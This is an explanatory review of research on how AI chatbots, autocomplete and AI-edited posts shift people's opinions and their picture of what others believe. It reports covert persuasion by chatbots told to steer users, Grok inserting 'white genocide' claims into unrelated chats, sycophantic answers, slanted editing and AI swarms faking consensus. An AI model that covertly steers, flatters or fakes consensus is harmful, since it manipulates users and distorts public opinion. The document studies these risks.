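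One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another denied being influenced, pointing out that they had rejected some suggestions. A third read the first few suggestions carefully, came to trust the assistant, and began accepting sentences before reading to the end. The assistant also influenced people who disliked its views. Some wrote rebuttals, so its suggestions still determined their topic.

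Writing times fit this account. People who had the assistant took an average of 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone, because reading and judging suggestions used up much of the time they saved on typing.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic, such as bullying or online news, roughly quadrupled the odds that a person's post covered it. For example, if 20% of writers would otherwise have mentioned bullying, about 50% would mention it after a suggestion. Even in the text people wrote themselves, the odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

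These figures probably exaggerate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever a person had already typed. Someone partway through a sentence about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and people with the favourable one wrote more about making connections around the world.

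Writers could reject any sentence, but they couldn't see which ideas the assistant had left out. Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about social media reads six complaints about it and nothing in its favour, and finds each complaint fair. She may conclude that it does more harm than good without making an obvious mistake at any step. The assistants in these experiments were manipulative by the definition used here, because the researchers had chosen a slant that affected what writers thought without the writers considering it, even though they did consider the individual sentences.

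### Why autocomplete had the larger effect

The experiments on chatbots and autocomplete seem to give different results on how much hidden influence can change people's minds. Limited exposure explains only part of the difference. Much of the rest may depend on whether people were already thinking about the issue when they encountered the AI's arguments.

| Influence | How the subject came up | Shift towards the AI's side |
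|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks on basic income over eight weeks | Users' conversations had to offer an opening | 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations) |
| Covert case for social media | Researchers paid users to discuss it | 0.17 standard deviations |
| One open conversation on basic income | Researchers set the subject | 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations) |
| Biased autocomplete in one essay | Researchers set the subject | Nearly 0.5 points |

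The points are on five-point scales. The issues and the people differed between rows, so small differences in the results mean little. But autocomplete that most people considered balanced moved opinions about as far as a chatbot that was plainly meant to persuade. Everyone in the autocomplete experiments was already writing about the issue when the suggestions appeared. With a general-purpose chatbot, the issue has to come up first, and when it does, the user usually wants something else, such as help with a budget.

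Autocomplete may also influence writers because they build on its suggestions. People tend to find reasons more convincing when they have produced or developed them themselves, as a writer does when she adds a story about her nephew to a suggested sentence on addiction. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. People might also adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or just have one side's arguments fresh in their minds.

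Outside experiments, autocomplete has few chances to influence political opinions, because most emails are about routine matters such as meetings and deliveries. People who choose to write about political issues probably also hold firmer views than people who do so for a survey.

Even a small average effect can matter in a close election. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers on the autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip a result. That is roughly 0.3% of the about seven million people who voted there in 2024, less than the 1-point shift in the field experiment. But that shift could have been due to chance, and the participants were paid to keep chatting, and the researchers had nudged them towards economic topics.

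### Steering that gets noticed

A company can expose more people to a message by having its chatbot raise a subject whether or not it fits the conversation. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The claims reached users, but they were so out of place that users noticed at once and newspapers soon reported on them.

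In the field experiment, even the restrained, covert chatbot aroused some suspicion. Compared with users of the ordinary chatbot, its users were 0.13 standard deviations more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 more likely to call it biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. The open conversation raised the sense of being persuaded by 1.55 standard deviations, about 12 times as much as the covert chatbot did.

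Users would probably have liked a more forceful chatbot less. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages that had led to a covert remark, generated new replies under the openly persuasive instructions, and scored both replies with a model trained to predict which replies users prefer. The covert reply scored higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the openly persuasive reply mentioned basic income.

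Suspicion of bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, some of the 2,144 participants read before their conversation that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party's sources. In one version they also saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. If users noticed that a company was steering its chatbot, the company could therefore lose influence as well as customers.

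Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to persuade people both effectively and secretly just by changing a chatbot's instructions. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users. The experiment also didn't test a model trained to persuade, or one that drew on slanted sources when it searched the web. A slight average rise in suspicion doesn't mean people worked out which opinion the chatbot was trying to change.

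### Leanings nobody chose

A chatbot may also favour one side without anyone telling it to. Jakesch and colleagues pointed out that a model can be "opinionated by accident", because it learns from text in which some views are more common than others. Later training on people's preferences may add another slant. These leanings can affect the answer whenever a user asks about politics. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

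In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered American voters discussed the presidential candidates with ordinary language models that had no instructions to persuade. Over five exchanges, the Democratic nominee's lead among these voters grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. But a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish the effect of a slant from the effect of learning accurate information that happens to favour one candidate.

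The Dutch data protection authority found clearer signs of a slant before the national election of October 2025. It gave four chatbots the political positions of made-up voters and asked which party suited them. The far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks–PvdA came first in 56% of cases, and some other parties almost never did, even when a voter's positions matched theirs exactly. This slant matters even if nobody intended it. A voter can notice a wrong match only by comparing the parties' programmes herself, which she hoped to avoid by using a chatbot.

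Chatbots can also lean towards whatever the user seems to want. MIT researchers studied 16 million chatbot answers about elections and found that they were sensitive to steering (reported in Kulp, 2025). Answers that lean towards the user could leave people on each side more certain than the evidence justifies, though they wouldn't push the electorate in one direction.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

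About one in five American voters said they consulted chatbots for election news and voting before the November 2026 midterms, according to a September survey described in Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026). Democrats and Republicans did so at similar rates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% of 1,892 registered voters polled in May planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to come across AI summaries in ordinary search results.

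Yet only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These figures are compatible with the surveys because they count conversations instead of people. Someone who talks to a chatbot 200 times in the autumn and asks about the ballot once counts as a user in the survey, but only 0.5% of her conversations are about the ballot.

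Chatbots often decline to pick a candidate when someone asks directly. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, a test by the marketing company Evertune, found that none of six AI products would name anyone when asked "who should I vote for". Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which offered to compare candidates by criteria he selected but said it shouldn't tell him how to vote. He still thought it was "kind of a people pleaser" that spoke well of whatever he leaned towards, Tech Times UK reports.

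A more specific question can lead a chatbot to name a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from finishing in the top two of the mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, instead of Nithya Raman. The advice didn't replace her values, since she had chosen the aim herself, but whether it served that aim depended on the polls. Because two candidates advance, a vote against Pratt helps most if it goes to the rival competing most closely with him for a place. A voter who doesn't check which rival that is has to trust the chatbot. Bass and Raman both advanced.

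Nobody has shown how many votes chatbot advice changed in the 2026 midterms. The best evidence on what voters learn comes from Britain, where Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that researching political issues with a chatbot increased people's knowledge about as much as searching the internet. That counts against the idea that asking chatbots about politics generally leaves people worse informed. But their answers on the midterms were uneven. Just before election day, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

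Omissions are harder to notice than errors. A voter may catch a wrong date when she looks up her polling place, but if a list leaves out a candidate she has never heard of, she can't consider that candidate. CyberScoop describes tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in which the error rates of two models had fallen to zero by 2026. But when researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time, and fewer than 40% of answers linked to a state election website.

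## How AI-written text changes what people think others believe

People learn what is normal from what others say and write, and AI now helps with much of the writing. If AI-assisted posts make their writers seem more certain or more extreme than they are, readers can misjudge public opinion even though nobody's opinion has changed. This mistake alone may change how readers behave, because people follow social norms based partly on what they believe about one another.

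### Being wrong together

People infer what their neighbours think from what those neighbours say and do, so they misjudge it when the neighbours keep their doubts to themselves. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one, and so act against their own view.

Campus drinking is the classic example of people misjudging what others believe. Princeton students typically thought they were more uneasy about it than their peers were. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes an earlier survey by Perkins and Berkowitz, in which almost two-thirds of students agreed that getting drunk occasionally is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements, but more than 60% thought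 one of those two described the general attitude on campus. Such an error can partly come true. At Princeton, male students' private attitudes moved over time towards the view they mistakenly attributed to the average student.

Silence can also keep people mistaken about what others believe. In Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the "spiral of silence", which *Examining the spiral of silence in offline and online expression* summarises, people who think they are in the minority say less because they fear isolation. The supposed majority view then takes up more of the public debate, and those who disagree with it feel even more alone.

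The best evidence that perceived norms affect behaviour comes from experiments that correct people's misperceptions of them. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed, even though they could earn money by guessing well.

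The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who were told the number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives, though the study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives found work. The information made no difference to men who hadn't underestimated their neighbours' support, which suggests that it worked by correcting that underestimate in the men who had.

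The mistake had an effect even though men who supported women's work underestimated other men's support by an average of only 6.7 percentage points. In a separate survey, misperceptions were small among men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives, and large among those who rarely did. Ordinary conversation seems to keep people's beliefs about one another's views fairly accurate, so it matters whether those beliefs stay accurate when AI writes part of the conversation.

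Schroeder and Prentice's own experiment provides weaker evidence but helps more to explain how a correction works. New students at Princeton discussed either how people misjudge one another's comfort with drinking or how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, 143 of them reported how much they drank. The first group averaged 3.1 drinks a week and the second 5.05, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. But the two groups gave similar estimates of the average student's comfort with drinking. Schroeder and Prentice therefore considered another explanation, that learning of other people's doubts had weakened the pressure to conform. If that is right, a norm can lose much of its force once people know that a few others dissent, and AI that hides dissent could help preserve the norm.

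### The impression a writer makes

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help with writing changes what readers infer about the writer. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions from a pool of 100. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph based on either the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. Writers edited the AI's paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then said whether they would rather use it or their own.

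A separate group of 10,017 readers, who weren't told that AI might be involved, rated the paragraphs on 29 dimensions. The main comparison left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph to the AI version, because people would be unlikely to send the AI version in those cases. AI changed readers' impressions on all 29 dimensions. The table shows some of these changes on scales from 0 to 100.

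| Readers' impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Political opinion is extreme | +4.5 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
| Writer is open to changing their views | −0.8 |
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Text is clear | +9.5 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Writer is friendly | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |

AI also made writers seem more privileged. It multiplied the odds that readers put a writer in a higher education category by 5.3, and in a higher income category by 4.4. For example, if 30% of readers would otherwise have placed a writer above a certain level of education, about 69% would do so after reading the AI-assisted paragraph. Writers also seemed much more likely to be native English speakers and slightly more likely to be White.

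Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate. It could have made them more accurate, since a clumsy paragraph can also misrepresent its author. Among writers who preferred the AI version, 52% said it reflected their opinion better than their own text did.

Distortion was greatest when the AI was given little information. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated from 0 to 100, the average change was 10.5 points when the AI received only a number and 10.2 when it received bullet points. The change fell to 6.0 points when the AI was given the full paragraph and told to improve it, and to 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it. The three models distorted impressions by nearly the same amount.

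Writers could have corrected the drafts, but they edited only 23% of them, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases. Yet when asked how acceptable various distortions would be, they rated seeming more politically extreme at an average of only 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for seeming clearer. They may not have connected the question with the draft in front of them. A woman who supports a congestion charge with some reservations can agree with every sentence of a firm paragraph in its favour and not notice that it leaves out her reservations. The same project tested several remedies, including warnings, which didn't make writers edit more. People might check a letter to their employer more carefully than a paragraph for a survey.

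### Fewer visible doubts

AI also made writers seem more alike on 22 of the 29 dimensions. Readers' ratings of confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 points for people's own paragraphs and 20.5 for the AI-assisted ones. A writer whose own text was at the 10th percentile for confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, while one at the 90th gained only 2.6. Part of that difference may be chance, because a writer who happens to get unusually low ratings for one paragraph will probably get higher ratings for the next. But this can't explain why the ratings as a whole were closer together.

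This finding suggests that AI could produce pluralistic ignorance without anyone keeping quiet. Suppose half the members of a residents' group are unsure about a plan to close their street to cars, and most of them have an AI tidy up their comments. A member who reads the discussion will find few people who sound unsure. Like the Princeton students who concluded that everyone else was comfortable, she may conclude that everyone else has made up their mind and keep her doubts to herself. Röttger and colleagues didn't test this, since their readers judged one writer at a time and never said what they thought the public believed.

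The drop in anger could mislead people in a similar way. If tenants with a broken heating system all send polite, hopeful messages, their landlord may think they don't much mind, and each tenant who sees the others' messages may think the same of them.

### Trust and persuasion

Two follow-up studies, with 8,798 new readers, tested whether these impressions affect what people do. In the first, 802 readers played a game in which they received 20p and could give any part of it to the writer of a paragraph. The researchers told them that the writer would get three times the gift and could send some back, so a larger gift meant more trust. Readers gave an average of 1.56p more to AI-assisted writers than to writers who had worked alone.

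In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs shifted their ratings 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people wrote without AI.

Both studies used pairs of paragraphs in which AI had changed readers' impressions either very little or a great deal.

| Advantage of the AI-assisted paragraph | Little distortion | Great distortion |
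|---|---|---|
| Money given to the writer | 0.58p | 2.49p |
| Movement in the reader's opinion | None detectable | 2.87 points |

Röttger and colleagues take these results to suggest that distortion produces the extra trust and persuasion. However, they chose the pairs and didn't vary distortion at random. AI changed impressions most when the original paragraph was weak, so the right-hand column may largely compare good writing with poor writing. Their measure of distortion also included how clear and informative the text seemed, and a reader who finds a clearer argument more persuasive hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Trusting the writer more is harder to justify, since a chatbot's fluency is poor evidence that the writer will return the money.

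Readers could take AI's role in a text into account if they knew about it, but they may seldom suspect it. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that Americans underestimate how many people use chatbots to write messages. They think their friends, relatives and close colleagues, whose opinions probably matter most to them, use chatbots for this even less than the public does.

### From one writer to public opinion

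Distorted impressions of individuals could add up. Suppose 40% of the opinions a reader meets are AI-assisted, and each seems 4.5 points more extreme than it would have in the writer's own words. The average opinion she meets then seems 0.40 × 4.5 = 1.8 points more extreme, though no one has changed their mind.

The true figure could be higher or lower. In a later study in which the AI worked only from bullet points, writers seemed 7.4 points more extreme, which would raise the result to about 3 points. But most people who use ChatGPT for writing ask it to work on text they have already written, and AI distorted impressions less when it had the writer's full paragraph. The illustration also assumes that readers judge public opinion by averaging what they read, but they may remember one furious post longer than ten mild ones.

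When AI makes people's writing more extreme, supporters of a policy seem more strongly for it and opponents more strongly against it. In an evenly split debate, readers would then overestimate how divided people are, but they wouldn't misjudge which view is more common unless AI shifted what people write towards one side.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found that language models tilted the stance of people's writing even when told to preserve its meaning. They asked nine models to turn human arguments into social media posts, or to improve existing posts, on 13 contested topics, then used software to score how far each text was for or against. The edits tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to go against atheism and the death penalty, according to the team's summary, *AI-powered social media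 can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026). The main analysis covered only edits that stayed on the writer's side of the question, because a writer would probably notice a reversal.

Asking a chatbot for its opinion wouldn't reliably reveal how it slants the text it edits. The models spoke favourably of atheism when the researchers asked them directly, but tended to make posts about atheism less favourable to it when editing them.

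Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what could happen if people took edited posts at face value. In each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of their starting opinion, with weight λ, and other people's opinions as they appear after editing, with weight 1 − λ. Editing keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion of the AI's. If AI edits every post, everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, then

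long-run shift = initial tilt × (1 − λ) ÷ [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)].

For example, suppose average support for a policy is 40 out of 100, people give their starting opinions a weight of 0.3 and the posts they read a weight of 0.7, and AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 80. Average support in the first posts is then 44, a tilt of 4 points. After reading them, people's own support averages 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 44 = 42.8. As people write new posts and AI tilts those too, average support eventually settles at about 47.6. This shift of 7.6 points is about 1.9 times the initial tilt, a ratio given by 0.7 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1).

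Simulations of abortion debates on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users assumed that 60% of them used AI to edit their posts. The long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times the initial tilt, and it was larger when the simulated users were less stubborn. But these users had no other source of opinions, whereas real people also hear from newspapers, churches and relatives. In the experiments, the effects of covert or open arguments also faded within weeks or months, which makes it doubtful that small tilts would accumulate as smoothly as they did in the simulations.

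Experiments have therefore shown that AI changes readers' impressions of individual writers, but its effect on a society's norms is still an inference. For norms to change, readers would have to base their picture of public opinion on these impressions and then act on that picture. The Saudi experiment supports the idea that people act on such a picture, but the men in it learned an exact number about people in the same room, which is far clearer than a faint impression from a few dozen posts.

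No published experiment appears to have shown people a discussion with AI-written comments and then asked them what most people think. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants guessed how strongly Democrats and Republicans would agree with a statement, before and after a conversation with an AI. Researchers could ask the same question about a discussion in which AI had edited none, some or all of the comments.

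### Summaries of what others think

The closest direct evidence is a study by Govers and colleagues, cited in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. AI-assisted posts might have roughly the opposite effect by making each writer seem more extreme. A reader could therefore overestimate disagreement after reading the comments, or underestimate it after reading only the summary. Govers and colleagues also found that people conformed more to the majority when they saw what percentage of commenters agreed, so even an accurate count can add to the pressure to conform.

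Summaries may also leave out dissenters. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when language models summarised sets of 300 opinions, they represented unusual opinions less well than others. The gap was about 34 times as large as the one between randomly chosen groups, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it may still have been small because the random gap was close to zero. If knowing about a few dissenters is enough to weaken a norm, leaving them out of a summary could have an effect out of proportion to their number.

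Wang and colleagues tested how much such summaries influence people, using Amazon's "Customers say" paragraphs. Their 278 participants rated four products after reading the description, and again after seeing an AI summary and some customer reviews, in either order. The summary had more influence when it came first. Reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second, and only reviews could displace a first impression. Participants consistently called the reviews more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more. Opinions about dog leashes and bin bags are easier to change than opinions about abortion, but websites that put an AI summary above the comments use the order in which the summary had more influence.

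A platform's instructions to its AI can also affect how readers see a single post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to a post, and ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion rights, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers traced the difference to one instruction telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. They didn't measure whether the explanations changed what readers thought of the writer or of public opinion.

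### Opinions from people who don't exist

AI can also write opinions for people who don't exist. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that one operator could run thousands of accounts for these invented people. The accounts could keep consistent identities, join different online communities, vary their wording and like one another's posts. They describe the danger of "synthetic consensus", which UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) explains as "the illusion that everyone agrees".

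People go along with a united group because they want to fit in or because they think the group probably knows something. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) applies these two reasons to groups of AI agents. A swarm of AI-run accounts could exploit both. If 200 apparent strangers say that a local clinic is unsafe, a reader may reasonably treat this as much better evidence than one complaint. But if one person controls all 200 accounts, their posts are no better evidence than a single complaint.

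Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and earlier campaigns give some reason for caution in predicting them. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human-run accounts to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes such accounts cheaper and more convincing, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will read them. Opinions and turnout are also the wrong measures for synthetic consensus, because a campaign could change what people think their neighbours believe without changing their own views.

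Suspicion of fake accounts could also make people underestimate how many others share a view. Schroeder and colleagues note that people may mistake real users for bots, and that false accusations can be used to discredit them. If 5,000 residents write to a council to oppose a new road, and many polish their letters with the same chatbot, the council may dismiss the letters as a bot campaign. Residents who hear this may conclude that hardly anyone shares their objection.

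## Whether a shared AI makes opinions and norms more uniform

A shared AI adviser could make people more alike, and AI-written posts can make them look more alike than they are. Researchers call a fall in variety homogenisation. The worry that a shared AI causes it combines three claims that need different evidence: that people's writing and speech become less varied, that their opinions do, and that norms become so fixed that new evidence can't shift them. The evidence is fairly strong for writing, mixed for opinions and thin for norms.

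### Writing and ideas

People who get ideas from AI tend to produce more creative work, but their ideas are more alike. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies, many of them using older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 8,214 participants in total. AI help raised the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered the diversity of their ideas by 0.86. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical idea produced with AI is more creative than about 61% of unaided ideas, and it is more similar to other people's ideas than about 80% of unaided ideas are.

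Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike depends on how they use it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) compared metaphors that native and non-native English speakers invented without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety. When the ideas came from AI, everyone's metaphors became more alike and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable, while AI refinement preserved both the variety and the advantage. But people whose ideas came from AI got higher ratings, so each writer has a reason to ask for ideas even though the collection becomes less varied.

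Most people who ask ChatGPT for help with writing already have a text, so the loss of ideas may be smaller in ordinary life than in experiments. But using AI to refine a text can still make people sound alike, as Röttger and colleagues found.

AI suggestions can also pull one culture's writing towards another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 60 people in India and 58 in the US wrote short texts, some of them with autocomplete from GPT-4o. The assistant tended to suggest pizza or sushi as a favourite food and Christmas as a favourite festival. Indians took about 53% of their text from it and Americans 42%, and the Indians' writing moved towards Western styles. The model adapted when the text already had an Indian context, so a writer who had typed "Diwali" would probably get suitable suggestions. The study was small, and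 its Indian participants worked on an international survey platform, so they may have known American culture better than most Indians do.

Some measures exaggerate how alike AI-written texts are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. The original research counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. But 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8, because both answered the same request. Some excess similarity remained after the team allowed for this. This problem matters less for experiments that compare people with and without AI on the same task, because the shared task raises similarity in both groups.

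Studies of larger collections of text have produced conflicting results. Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that writing assistants reduced variation in complexity and weakened the marks of individual authors, as summarised in *SlopBench* (2026). The core content of the texts stayed the same, according to the review of earlier research in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). But when *SlopBench* compared AI-written texts with a separate collection of human reference texts, every model's output was more diverse than the human texts. Both results can be true, because Sourati and colleagues measured what a tool removes from a person's own draft.

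### AI's favourite words in human speech

People can paste a word into their writing without adopting it, so speech is a better test of whether AI changes how they express themselves. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found early signs of AI-style words in machine-learning conference talks, though speakers often prepare such talks in advance. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, have since extended their work to 737,083 hours of podcasts, up to April 2026, keeping only conversations that software classified as unscripted.

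Early versions of ChatGPT used "delve" unusually often. Researchers estimated how often podcasters would have said it without ChatGPT by combining the frequencies of other words that ChatGPT didn't favour and whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

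Use of "delve" then fell, and by the end of the period science and technology podcasters were using it about 15% less than the estimate. The decline began around the time OpenAI changed its free model and people began to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed popular. People can apparently abandon an AI-influenced habit, but only after they notice it.

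An experiment with 496 people suggests that people usually don't notice when they pick up a chatbot's words. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed the pattern. People also pick up words from one another, and Yakura and colleagues say the effect is comparable in size, but one chatbot can have the same conversation with millions of people. The experiment measured word choice rather than opinions, and the three-minute delay was too short to show a lasting change.

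### Learning an AI's bias

People can also absorb judgements from AI. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) describes experiments with 1,401 participants that followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to other people. First, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on these answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

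The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a bias of 3 percentage points toward "sad", it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it classified every group of faces as sad. If the faces don't help predict the label, always choosing the slightly more common label produces the most matches.

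New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, giving their own answer each time before seeing the program's. They chose "more sad" about half the time at first, and 61% of the time by the last block of trials. Because they answered first, they had learned the bias and weren't just copying. In other versions, the researchers used human answers or mislabelled the source of the answers.

| Source of the second answer | What participants believed | "More sad" answers | Changed their answer after a disagreement |
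|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61% in the last block | 33% |
| AI | Human | 55% in the last block | 17% |
| Human | AI | 55% in the last block | 32% |
| Human | Human | 51% on average, no clear rise | 11% |

People deferred more often when they believed they were dealing with an AI, whether or not they were. In an experiment with moving dots, a biased algorithm made people's independent estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. In another experiment, participants looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a white man when asked who was probably a financial manager.

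Later researchers took up the idea of a loop in which AI learns people's biases and makes them stronger. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites the finding but notes that sorting images in a laboratory is unlike ordinary use. The experimenters also didn't retrain the program on the second group's answers, so the experiment went round the loop only once. And people have little reason to defend a guess about faces they saw for half a second, unlike a view on abortion that they may have defended for years.

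### An illustration: one adviser for everyone

Simple arithmetic can show where repeatedly consulting an AI might lead. In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot described people repeatedly averaging their own beliefs with those of people they trust. The following illustration applies a similar idea to the earlier example of wedding guests who ask a chatbot how much money to give.

Suppose a chatbot tells guests that £60 is the right amount, and each consultation moves a guest a fraction *w* of the way towards that figure. If *w* = 0.1, a guest who thought £30 was right moves to £33, and one who thought £70 was right moves to £69, so the gap between them shrinks from £40 to £36. Each round leaves 90% of the gap, so after ten rounds about 35% of it (0.9¹⁰) remains, or about £14. The gap shrinks at the same rate whatever figure the chatbot gives, provided it gives both guests the same figure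 and they move the same fraction of the way towards it.

Now suppose the chatbot also learns from its users, so that in each round its figure moves a fraction *r* of the way towards the guests' average. Call that average *m* and the chatbot's figure *a*. If both update together, *m* rises by *w*(*a* − *m*) while *a* falls by *r*(*a* − *m*). The increase in *r* × *m* exactly cancels the decrease in *w* × *a*, so the sum *rm* + *wa* stays constant. The chatbot and the guests therefore all settle at

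(*r* × starting mean + *w* × AI's starting view) ÷ (*r* + *w*).

If the guests start with a mean of £50, the chatbot starts at £60, *w* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.05, the final figure is (2.5 + 6) ÷ 0.15, or about £56.70. The guests' average moves two-thirds of the way to the chatbot's starting figure because they adjust towards the chatbot twice as fast as it adjusts towards them. Retraining the chatbot on users' views therefore pulls the final figure closer to their original average, but it doesn't preserve the differences between them.

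The illustration assumes that everyone consults the chatbot equally often and gets the same answer, that the effect never fades, and that nobody learns anything from friends, their own bank balances or other weddings. Changing these assumptions changes the result a good deal.

| Change | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| The chatbot never learns from users | Everyone settles at £60 |
| The chatbot learns as fast as the guests do | Everyone settles at £55 |
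| Two rival chatbots start at £40 and £60, and each learns only from its own half of the guests | The halves settle at £43.30 and £56.70 |
| In each round, experience also pulls guests a tenth of the way back to their starting views | Half the original differences remain, and the average returns to £50 |

Experience makes the biggest difference. If guests keep checking the chatbot's advice against their own budgets, the advice gradually adjusts to what they can afford and the initial figure of £60 stops mattering, but the guests still end up more alike than they began. New information that reached everyone, such as news of a price rise, would shift the average instead.

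Rival chatbots preserve variety only if they give different advice. In the example, they also create a division between two groups that started with the same average. Personalised answers slow the convergence. If each guest hears a figure halfway between their own and the chatbot's, about 60% of the gap remains after ten rounds. A sycophantic chatbot that agreed with everyone wouldn't reduce the gap at all.

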